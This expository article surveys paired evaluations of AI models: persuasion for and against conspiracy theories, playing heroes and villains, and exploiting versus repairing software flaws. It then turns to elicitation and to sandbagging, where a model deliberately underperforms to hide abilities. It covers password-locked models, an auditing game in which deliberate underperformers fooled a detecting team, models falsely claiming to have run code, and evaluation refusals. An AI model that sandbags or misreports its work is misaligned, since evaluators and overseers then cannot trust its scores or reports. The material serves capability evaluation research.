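A model may do the opposite of what it usually does in some contexts, but do it badly. To measure both whether it will do the opposite and how well, researchers run paired tests, which compare a behaviour and its opposite using the same model, materials and scoring. They have done this for persuasion, for playing heroes and villains, and for attacking and repairing software.

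### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues come closest to an ideal paired test. The four studies had 3,996 participants, whose initial belief in their chosen theory had to fall between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale, so everyone had room to move in either direction. Participants typically sent four or five messages. In three of the studies, the researchers instructed the model to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence.

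In Study 1, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it debunked it. The difference of about 1.5 points could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a 1-point advantage for debunking to a 4-point advantage for promotion. A large average advantage for either side is therefore unlikely, though the experiment doesn't prove that the two effects are equal.

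Debunking produced large changes in belief more often than promotion did, a difference the averages do not show. It moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far and more often produced small shifts. Costello and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, but they found the same pattern in Study 4.

| Study and model | Change in belief when promoting | Change in belief when debunking |
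|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2: Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3: Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | +4.55 | −10.98 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The standard GPT-4o did about as well as the version without safeguards, because it too argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to. In Study 4, Claude had a larger effect when promoting theories and Gemini when debunking them, so neither promoting nor debunking had a consistent advantage.

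The instruction to use only true claims, in Study 3, had a much larger effect than OpenAI's safeguards. It barely affected debunking, but it cut the effect of promotion by more than half. Part of the reason is that the model sometimes switched sides. The average effect therefore mixes two things, which a simple formula separates:

average change = p × (change when the model argues as told) + (1 − p) × (change when it does not),

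where p is the share of conversations in which the model argues for the side it was given. In Study 3, p was 85.2% for promotion. In the remaining conversations, the model often drifted into arguing against the theory as it presented accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. For the overall result to be a rise of 4.55 points, belief must have risen by about 7.8 points when the model did as told. Compared with Study 2, promotion lost about 7 points, of which roughly 4 came from less persuasive arguments and 3 from switching sides. This is only a rough split, since the model may have switched sides on the theories that were hardest to defend truthfully.

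Whether a model is equally good at promoting and debunking therefore depends on whether it is allowed to lie. The case against a false theory seldom needs invented evidence, and an automated fact-check rated about 91% of the participants' theories as false. But GPT-4o could still mislead people when told to be truthful, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context. With that instruction, 5.9% of its claims in favour of the theories were false, compared with 22.8% without it in Study 2. Most of its claims for the theories were therefore accurate even without the instruction, which is good evidence that promoting and debunking them draw on much of the same knowledge. Other models relied far more on false claims in Study 4, where 82% of Grok 4's claims for the theories and 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's were false.

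Study 4 also included GPT-5.2. When told to promote a theory, it did so in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points on average. That average mostly reflects how seldom the model followed the instruction, so it is evidence of the model's disposition under one set of instructions and does not show that GPT-5.2 is incapable of promoting a conspiracy theory. Costello and colleagues did not retrain the model or remove its safeguards, so its capability could be much higher. Its tendency to refuse or argue back is still an obstacle for someone who can only send it prompts.

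The effect of an argument also depends on the people who hear it. In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of participants who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude promoted the theory, belief rose by 23.2 points, but the share who would post in favour of it rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

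This asymmetry appeared even among people whose belief had not moved towards the model's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, the asymmetry comes from the audience, not from a difference in the model's skill. These models would seem much better at debunking than at its opposite if an evaluator measured only sharing, but about equally good at both if the evaluator measured only belief.

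Corrective conversations also reversed the effect of promoting a theory, but not the effect of debunking one. After Study 1, participants had a second conversation that rebutted the false claims the model had made when promoting the theory. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In Study 4, participants who had heard a theory debunked also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of the debunking persisted. However, these corrections came within minutes, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

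For most of the models tested, reversing the instructions was enough to obtain either behaviour. When they were free to lie, they were also roughly equally good at both, as measured by the average change in belief among undecided people. The experiments excluded firm believers and firm sceptics, who may be easier to move in one direction than the other.

### Playing heroes and villains

Acting has no natural scale like the belief ratings, so a comparison of heroes and villains depends on someone's judgement of the performance. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels:

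- Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*.
- Flawed but good characters, who mean well but may use questionable methods.
- Egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily wishing anyone harm.
- Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon, the cruel young king in *Game of Thrones*.

Each model received a description of the character and the scene, along with an instruction to perform the part as an expert actor. Other language models then looked for places where the performance didn't fit the character, and rated each one from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

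S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T,

where D is the sum of these ratings, M is the highest single rating and T is the number of times the character speaks. A performance with one inconsistency rated 4 and four turns of dialogue would score 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 3.2.

The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. By the formula, the total drop of 0.59 equals about one extra minor inconsistency per performance, so the models were only slightly worse at villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, with villains only 0.09 lower, so selfishness seems to have caused more trouble than malice.

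Yi and colleagues argue that safety training makes it hard for models to portray deceit and selfishness. The scores support this, since characters lost more points on average for negative traits than for positive ones. Four versions of Claude, which they describe as having strong safety training, ranked between 10th and 16th out of 18 at playing villains, although all four were near the top of a general ranking of chatbots.

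Some of the other results fit this explanation less well. Models received a larger average penalty for loyal paragons (3.43) than for cruel villains (3.33), though loyalty hardly conflicts with safety training. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.75 points lower on villains than on paragons, but the drop was nearly as large (0.72 points) for Grok 4 Fast, which Yi and colleagues do not single out for strong safety training.

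The models may lack the skill to portray a subtle villain. Given a scene in which two scheming rulers from a fantasy series try to outwit each other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. It made the rulers cruder, whereas a model too kind to play villains would be expected to make them nicer. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages deceit more strongly than aggression. But a battle of wits is also harder to write than a quarrel, because the writer has to keep track of what each character knows and is hiding. To separate these explanations, researchers could give the models good characters who need just as much cunning, such as a detective who tricks a murderer into confessing. If the models played the detective well and the schemer badly, lack of skill could not be the whole explanation.

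If the models can play villains but hold back, removing their safety training should narrow the gap. A developer could check this by running the same test on a helpful-only version. Outside researchers could fine-tune an open model on villains from the rest of the collection, which contains about 54,600 portrayals, roughly 1,400 (2.6%) of them villains. They would also need to train another copy on the same number of heroes, since any such training might improve a model's acting in general. Yi and colleagues tested the models without further training or worked examples, so their scores can't distinguish a lack of skill from reluctance.

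The gap could also come from the scoring. The raters were language models, which might be worse at recognising a convincing villain than a convincing hero. The formula also gives longer performances higher scores. If villains spoke four fewer times than heroes on average, this alone would lower their scores by 0.6, enough to explain the whole gap. Scoring the dialogue from the original books would be a simple way to check. If the original Joffrey also scored lower than the original Valjean, the problem would be in the scoring.

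Yi and colleagues found that the decline remained when they changed the prompt from third person to first person, and when they let the models reason before answering. These checks make it unlikely that one particular phrasing caused the gap, but they leave all three explanations open. The experiment provides good evidence that prompts can bring out both kinds of character, and weaker evidence that models are less skilled at one of them.

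### Attacking and repairing the same programs

For software, a computer can check many of the results. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, collected 40 real flaws in 25 systems, for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. They gave AI agents three kinds of task:

- Detect: find a flaw without being told where it is, and demonstrate it with a working exploit.
- Exploit: write an exploit for a particular flaw, given a report that describes it.
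- Patch: repair a particular flaw, given details of it.

An exploit had to work on the flawed program and fail on a repaired version. A repair had to stop a known exploit and leave the program working. Each agent had up to three attempts at each task. The researchers tested two of the models both in a commercial coding agent made by the model's developer and in a simpler agent they had built themselves.

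| Model and agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 in OpenAI's Codex CLI | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| o3 in the custom agent | 0% | 37.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's Claude Code | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the custom agent | 5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| o4-mini in OpenAI's Codex CLI | 5% | 32.5% | 90% |

The models looked much better at repair than at attack when they ran in the commercial agents, but o3, Claude and three other models were about equally good at both in the custom agent. A model's weights alone therefore don't determine how its skill at attack compares with its skill at repair.

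The commercial agents' main advantage was probably their tools for editing code. Codex, for example, has a tool that checks whether an edit is valid before applying it and reports the error if it isn't. The custom agent had to make every change through typed commands, and in one task GPT-4.1 spent many steps trying to get its repair into the file. The custom agent was also limited to 50 model calls and a fairly short memory, limits the commercial agents didn't have. Claude's repairs in the custom agent stopped the exploit for 34 of the 40 flaws, but only 24 of them left the program working. In Claude Code, its repairs stopped all 40 exploits, and 35 left the program working.

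Editing tools help less with writing an exploit, which is often a short script. Testing the exploit before submission seems to matter more. In 20 of its 27 successful attacks in the custom agent, Claude had tested the exploit first and could correct its mistakes.

Refusals may also explain part of the difference. With o3, Codex refused in 14.1% of runs and the custom agent in 0.37%. The custom agent's prompt described the model as a cybersecurity expert working on a bug bounty. If many of Codex's refusals came in the exploit tasks, its score on those tasks understates what o3 could do.

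An evaluator following the working formula for capability should take the best score that any setup achieves. For Claude, this gives at least 67.5% for attack and 87.5% for repair, a gap of 20 points. Repair led by 30 points in Claude Code, while attack led by 7.5 points in the custom agent. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 40 flaws. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the scores would vary with a different selection of systems and flaws. The two Codex agents were clearly better at repair than all five custom agents, but no difference between agents at attack was large enough to rule out chance.

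These scores also date from May 2025, so they are weak evidence of how good current models are. They are useful mainly as a warning that when an evaluator tests attack and repair with one agent, the results may reflect how well that agent's tools suit each task.

### When a repair counts as a repair

A successful attack is easier to confirm than a successful repair. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a working exploit proves the attack succeeded. But a repair that stops the known exploit may leave other routes of attack open or disable something users need. Lenient grading therefore tends to inflate repair scores more than attack scores.

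*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 213 program-repair tasks under increasingly strict requirements. The three best agents passed more than 97% of the tasks when a repair only had to stop one known crash. When it had to stop several related crashes, they passed 75–82%, and when it also had to preserve the program's normal behaviour, they passed about half. In one example, a faulty instruction in one part of a program led to a crash in another. The agent added a check where the program crashed and left the fault in place, so the program could still produce wrong results without crashing.

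BountyBench checked that programs kept working after each repair, so its repair scores are probably less inflated than those from a test that checks only a single crash. But it tested each repair against only one exploit, and some of the repairs counted in the 90% might have failed against a second exploit.

Memorization may also inflate scores. On an older set of 300 public flaws, Shen and colleagues found that on average 25% of the agents' repairs closely resembled those the programs' developers had published. A model that has seen the published repair may reproduce it without working out the problem. It may also have seen a published exploit, so memorization could distort either score.

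### Attack and repair in late 2026

By late 2026, some models were doing better at attacking software than at repairing it. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) gave three agents the same 209 publicly known flaws in how programs handle memory, to exploit and to repair. The agents received the same information about each crash for both tasks. An attack passed if it produced observable signs of exploitation, and a repair passed if the program still built and those signs disappeared.

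| Model | Flaws exploited | Flaws repaired | Minimum number both exploited and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | 170 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | 78 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | 127 |

The last column follows from the other two. If GPT-5.5 exploited 201 of the 209 flaws and repaired 178, it must have done both for at least 201 + 178 − 209 = 170 of them. This is strong evidence for the second strength of the symmetry claim, since the same model produced both behaviours on the same flaws. The overlap is also more informative than average scores, because a model could score 50% on both tasks by exploiting one half of the flaws and repairing the other half.

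It is much more doubtful that the models are equally good at attack and repair. GPT-5.5 and Claude were clearly better at attack by this measure. GPT-5.3-Codex was slightly better at repair, but that difference could be due to chance. The results also varied with the kind of flaw. Claude exploited all 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, but repaired only 11.

The two OpenAI models ran in the same agent software, which makes them easier to compare. GPT-5.5 exploited 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more, so the two skills need not improve at the same rate. A developer who tracked only repair scores would have missed the large improvement in exploiting flaws.

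Heldt and colleagues also built five private test environments, to reduce the chance that models had seen the answers in training. Average repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in the other three. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 and 0.23. However, the two tasks have different rules for partial credit, so a higher attack score does not establish greater skill at attack. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, repair led by 0.07 across 15 matched pairs of tasks, but leaving out a single environment put attack ahead by 0.17, so there were too few tasks to establish which the model is better at.

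Some tests also measure separately whether an agent can identify a security flaw and whether it can exploit it. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents compiled programs from before and after a security update, without the source code. The strongest agent identified the flaw in 88% of 100 tasks but exploited it in only 20%. Safeguards were off, so refusals can't explain much of this gap.

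An earlier test on smart contracts, programs that handle money on a blockchain, found a similar gap. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, report that agents in the original benchmark exploited up to 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. In March 2026 they tried newer agents on 22 real incidents that happened after the models' release. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but all 110 attempts at a complete attack failed. The new tasks were also harder, because the agents got no hints and had to make a profit. Newer models may well do better, but a high exploit score on prepared tasks was a poor guide to these agents' performance on complete attacks.

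### One flaw for the attacker, every flaw for the defender

A model that is equally good at exploiting and repairing any single flaw might still not be equally useful to attackers and defenders. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and success with one doesn't affect the chance of success with another. A defender who fixes each flaw 80% of the time will fix all ten about 11% of the time. An attacker who can exploit each flaw 20% of the time will get in about 89% of the time. Flaws in real programs are often related, and an agent that recognises one may recognise the rest, so the true difference is probably smaller.

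CWE-bench tests the defender's side of this. In each of its 250 tasks, an agent has to audit a real program that the researchers have made insecure. The agent isn't told what kind of flaw to look for, where it is or how many places need fixing. A repair passes only if it blocks the researchers' exploits and the program's existing features still work. Each agent made four attempts at every task. In November 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of its attempts and solved 79% of the tasks at least once. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 64% and 73%.

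These figures show the progress of automated repair, but CWE-bench has no matching attack task, so they can't show whether the same agents are better at attack. They may also understate the agents' ability to repair, because an attempt counts as a failure if it is blocked by the developer's safety filter, which is meant to stop attacks.

The repairs in Heldt and colleagues' private environments fared much worse when an attacker could respond to them. In each of 117 rounds, a defending agent changed the code and an attacking agent then tried to defeat the change. The attacker won 115 rounds. That count exaggerates how often attackers got past a sound repair, because the attacker also won whenever the repair broke the program or failed to build. The rounds also continued earlier sessions, so they are not independent trials. In a separate analysis of 524 tests in which the original exploit no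 longer worked, at least one other exploit succeeded in 92, though some tests were on unfinished repairs.

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) propose keeping agents that can attack in closed environments and using what they find to train agents that only defend. This works only if an agent can learn to repair flaws from those findings without also learning to exploit them. The paired tests give some evidence that this is possible, since finding a flaw often wasn't enough to exploit it. But GPT-5.5 could do both for at least 170 of 209 flaws, so training an agent only on repairs wouldn't show that it can't attack.

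## Elicitation: telling an absent ability from a withheld one

Suppose a developer trains an agent only to repair software, and the agent then fails at every attack its evaluators ask for. The agent may lack the ability, or it may have refused, misread the task, struggled with poor tools or failed on purpose (sandbagging). Evaluators use elicitation to rule out explanations other than inability.

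A success is stronger evidence of what an agent can do than a failure is of what it can't. A single working exploit proves that the agent can write one, provided its prompt didn't contain the answer. If all of n independent attempts fail, evaluators can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 attempts. But this limit applies only to the prompt, tools and model version they tested. The same agent might succeed half the time with a better prompt, so a measured capability is normally only a minimum.

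### The ladder of methods

Evaluators usually start with prompts, because prompting requires only the access an ordinary user has. A clearer instruction or a few worked examples can help a model that has misunderstood the task or the expected form of the answer. Details that ought to be irrelevant can also matter. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. But evaluators can only try the prompts they think of.

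Repeated attempts cost little more than computing time. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), which compares eight developers' practices, mentions five-attempt results among those reported for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The higher figure matters more if the user can recognise a success. An attacker can run five exploits and keep the one that works, but an amateur with five conflicting laboratory procedures may have no safe way to tell which is right.

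Better tools and agent software take engineering work, but they can greatly change the result, as they did for repairs in BountyBench. The score then measures the model together with its tools, which is also what a real attacker would have. This step is still needed alongside more powerful methods, because fine-tuning a model doesn't show how much it would gain from tools.

Testing a version of the model without refusal training removes the most obvious reason it might withhold an ability. Outside evaluators usually need the developer to supply this version, unless they have the weights. If it fails a task, refusal probably isn't the cause, but the cause may still be something other than a lack of ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training against refusals might remove only the open ones and teach a model to underperform without saying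 so.

Evaluators can fine-tune a model on demonstrations, training it to imitate correct answers to some tasks and then testing it on others. This can override a habit of failing that prompting has not changed. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on demonstrations as the most widely adopted approach to recovering hidden abilities. The method requires good answers to train on and access to either the model's weights or the developer's fine-tuning service.

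Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's own attempts, so it could bring out abilities that nobody can demonstrate. But it has nothing to reinforce if the model never succeeds, whether because it lacks the ability or because it fails deliberately. In a simple version that Greenblatt and colleagues used, the model attempts 640 problems, the researchers fine-tune it on the best 64 answers, and the process repeats. A model with a 1% success rate would produce about 6 correct answers in the first round, so roughly 10% of the answers it trained on would be correct, and its success rate could climb from there. If the success rate were one in 100,000, the model would probably not produce a single correct answer even in 50 rounds.

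### Models locked with a password

To find out how well these methods work, researchers need a model with an ability that it doesn't show. In 2024 they knew of only a few natural examples, so Greenblatt and colleagues built their own, which they called password-locked models. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect good answers to a set of problems, along with answers from a much weaker model.
2. Fine-tune a capable model to give good answers when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate the weak model when it doesn't.
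3. Use the password to check that the model still has the ability.
4. Try to recover the ability without the password.

The usual password was an ordinary sentence telling the model to read the problem carefully. When the prompt didn't include it, a coding model with 7 billion parameters wrote programs about as badly as a model with 1 billion.

The researchers locked models on five tasks: writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and a toy task in which a small network applies a series of simple functions to four numbers. For the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and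 colleagues suggest this is because a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

In a model password-locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations from one subject also restored performance in the other, even when each subject had its own password.

Poor demonstrations were much less effective. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model that was often wrong, ended up better than Llama but often well below their hidden level, however many examples they saw. This is a serious limitation when a model's abilities exceed those of the people writing the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological and cyber abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so the results may have understated its abilities.

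Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model imitated a weak model that almost never solved a problem, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

Unlocking a model with one demonstration is probably close to the best case. For most tasks, the locked model had learned to imitate good answers from another copy of the same model, which the researchers had trained specially for that task, so the ability may have been unusually easy to reach. In two of four tasks, even fine-tuning on a few *weak* answers slightly improved performance, which suggests that almost any further training could disturb the lock. In the toy task, networks locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as networks locked afterwards, but they all unlocked eventually,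 and the number of examples was still small.

### A game of finding the sandbaggers

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models had hidden abilities, but an evaluator normally doesn't. Taylor and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, studied this problem with a game between two teams of three or four people. The first team prepared five models and chose five tests. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, were password-locked. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three were benign, although two of them had distracting behaviours, such as switching languages mid-answer.

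The second team had to find the sandbaggers. It had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, and then another 80 in which it could also train them. Its confidence that each model was sandbagging changed as follows:

| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
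| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team was right only about Oak, and random guessing would have done better on average. The team wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. The rules rewarded confident answers, so these figures probably overstate the team's confidence.

Behavioural tests misled the team most. The team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers but a good deal in those of the benign models. Yew was in effect a copy of the small, trusted model the team had for comparison, but the team expected something more capable and became suspicious of its ordinary mistakes. Prompting was no more reliable. Many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the benign models' scores at least as much as the sandbaggers'.

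The team also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. The probes gave high readings for Cedar across many tests, more consistently than for any other model. But some of the models' harmless habits also produced high readings, and the probes didn't work at all on Oak. The team had no good way to confirm that the probes were detecting deception, so it gave them little weight, although relying on them would have improved its predictions somewhat.

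Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a test brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers on that test. Cedar's gains were large enough to convince the team that it was sandbagging, and training it on a single science question raised its hacking score by 17 percentage points. Training Oak on other tasks didn't improve its hacking, and the team ran out of time before it could train Oak on a hacking challenge, so it wrongly became less suspicious of Oak. A model that withholds only one ability may therefore need demonstrations of exactly that ability. For an agent trained to repair software, this would mean demonstrations of attacks, because more examples of repair might not bring out a hidden attack skill.

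Training the models not to refuse did not help. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most of the tests also fell. Earlier studies had recovered hidden abilities this way, often with training examples much closer to the tests.

Even the best method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Baobab, a benign model, gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions after one demonstration, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune models on the tests for dangerous capabilities whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This seems sensible because a score that is too low is a problem whatever the cause.

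The game had only one detecting team, and all the tests had clear right answers. Password locks may be easier to undo than sandbagging a model devises on its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence that reading answers and varying prompts can fail than that fine-tuning will always succeed.

### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

After the game, the researchers fine-tuned Oak on one hacking demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. Giving Oak its password raised the score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning had evidently done more than remove the lock. The effect was more extreme in noughts and crosses, another of the tests, because the opponent always played the same way. A model could learn the moves from one demonstration and score close to 100%.

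A similar objection applies to any success after fine-tuning, since the evaluators may have taught the model an ability it lacked. If they did, a repair agent that attacks software after such training is no evidence that the ability to repair software comes with the ability to attack it.

The usual reply is to count the examples and compare the total with the number needed by a model known to lack the ability. Donoway and colleagues explain why a model that already has the ability should need fewer. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could give the number, describe the question as a simple addition problem, or offer 2 × 2. One example is enough to show a model that can already add which kind of answer the evaluators want, but it won't teach arithmetic to a model that can't. Skills with many separate parts take even more examples to learn. If a skill has 50 parts and each example covers one at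 random, covering all 50 takes about 225 examples on average.

Suppose evaluators fine-tune two models on demonstrations of attacks. One is the repair agent. The other is a control, a model of the same size and general ability whose developers kept all material about attacks out of its training. These invented figures show how often each one succeeds on new targets:

| Demonstrations | Repair agent | Control |
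|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 55% | 3% |
| 100 | 62% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 69% |

Before any training, the repair agent and the control are indistinguishable. The repair agent reaches 55% after ten demonstrations, while the control needs about 1,000, so the repair agent must already have had most of the skill. After 10,000 demonstrations the two models look alike again, so evaluators who checked only the final scores could not tell where the ability came from.

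*Bits That Count*, which applies Donoway and colleagues' measure of how much a model learns, found that revealing an ability in real models took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to reach comparable performance. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. That seems too few parameters to contain a whole new skill.

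The comparison is harder to interpret when the control is a different size from the model being tested. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 examples of written reasoning greatly improved a model with 32 billion parameters, but versions with 1.5 and 7 billion improved little or got worse. The larger model may have had a latent ability that the smaller ones lacked, but larger models may also learn faster in general, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

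Early gains can also mislead, because a model quickly learns the format of an answer. Suppose a test accepts only replies that begin "The answer is". A model that knows the answers but not the format will score zero, then improve sharply after a few examples. Training loss will also fall sharply for a model that has learned only the opening words. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

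Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use the same kind of comparison to look for hidden dispositions. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a behaviour but let only a small share of the parameters change, which makes new behaviour hard to learn. They then calculate

score with limited training ÷ score with full training.

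Kane and colleagues ran one of their tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with public weights. An earlier search through many prompts had found some that made it claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5% of the trainable parameters change, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. When they let all the trainable parameters change, the difference disappeared, much as in the last row of the invented table.

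A model that learns a behaviour slowly may already have been capable of it, though. Kane and colleagues also built a model that did only part of its work when it seemed that nobody would check. It struggled to relearn this behaviour, as did the four comparison models that were learning it for the first time. The researchers haven't yet compared their method with other techniques in a realistic audit, where evaluators wouldn't know which behaviour to look for.

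### How much elicitation is enough

Since no number of failures proves that an ability is absent, evaluators need another reason to stop testing. The European Union's code for developers of the most capable general-purpose models bases the required effort on the likely threat. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers who sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods must minimise both underestimation of the model's abilities and deception by the model, and must match both what potential misusers could do and how the model is expected to be used. Examples include extra computing time, tools, agent software, prompts and fine-tuning. The code itself, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), allows a less advanced method if that is enough to rule out the risk conclusively.

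Under this standard, the right amount of elicitation depends on how the developer releases the model. Prompts, repeated attempts and tools may be enough for a model that criminals can reach only through a chat window, but evaluators also have to fine-tune a model whose weights are public. Sandbagging is a reason to fine-tune even a model with secret weights, since a model that fails a test on purpose might still help a criminal later.

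Elicitation methods also improve, so a result that met the standard when evaluators obtained it may not meet it a year later. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) compared several methods on models with hidden abilities. Fine-tuning worked, but steering failed on the models whose locks were hardest to remove. In August 2026, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* reported that a more targeted form of steering did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models, with fewer resources. However, a steering direction that undid sandbagging caused by a prompt didn't work on sandbagging instilled by fine-tuning, or vice versa, so evaluators can't assume that one direction works on both.

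Evaluators can also test their own methods. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* treats the choice of method as an experimental question, because there are many ways to improve a model's performance after training. Password-locked models are useful for this because evaluators know in advance which ability is hidden. If a method can't recover a known ability from a locked model, its failure to find an ability in a new model is weak evidence that the ability is absent. Success on a locked model is more encouraging, but a naturally withheld ability may be harder to recover.

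## Giving wrong answers on purpose

When evaluators can't fine-tune a model, its wrong answers may still give them evidence of sandbagging. Deliberate error is also an unusually clean test of whether a model that can produce a behaviour can also produce its opposite, because the question, format and scoring are the same for right and wrong answers.

### What a score below chance proves

On a test of 100 questions with four options each, someone who guesses at random expects to get 25 right. The standard deviation is √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3, so roughly 95% of guessers score between 17 and 33. The binomial formula, which Steffens, Steffens and Marcrum (2020), in *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, apply to hearing tests, gives the probability of each exact score:

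P(k) = C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where n is the number of questions, k is the number of right answers, p is the chance of guessing one question correctly, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of n. Adding up the probabilities of every score from 0 to 10 gives 0.000137, so only about one guesser in 7,300 would do that badly. A score of 20 or lower proves very little, because about 15% of guessers would get one.

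A score of 10 is therefore strong evidence that the test-taker was not guessing blindly. It doesn't prove that the test-taker knew the right answers, because avoiding the right answer only requires recognising one wrong option. A student who can spot one absurd option in every question could choose it each time and score zero. If the same student tried to do well, they could rule out the absurd option and guess among the other three, but their expected score would be only 33%.

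Such a score doesn't prove intent either. Steffens and colleagues point out that a technical fault or a misunderstanding of the task can produce very low scores. People who answer honestly could also score very low on a test built around popular misconceptions.

### Tests for feigned memory loss

Psychologists apply this reasoning to defendants who say they can't remember a crime. They ask about details of the crime and offer one true answer and one false but plausible one for each. Someone with genuine amnesia should get about half right. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* (Zago, Piacquadio and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant in which a man charged with murdering his wife studied 20 words and then had to pick each one from a pair. He picked only three correctly. Someone guessing would score three or lower about once in 780 tests.

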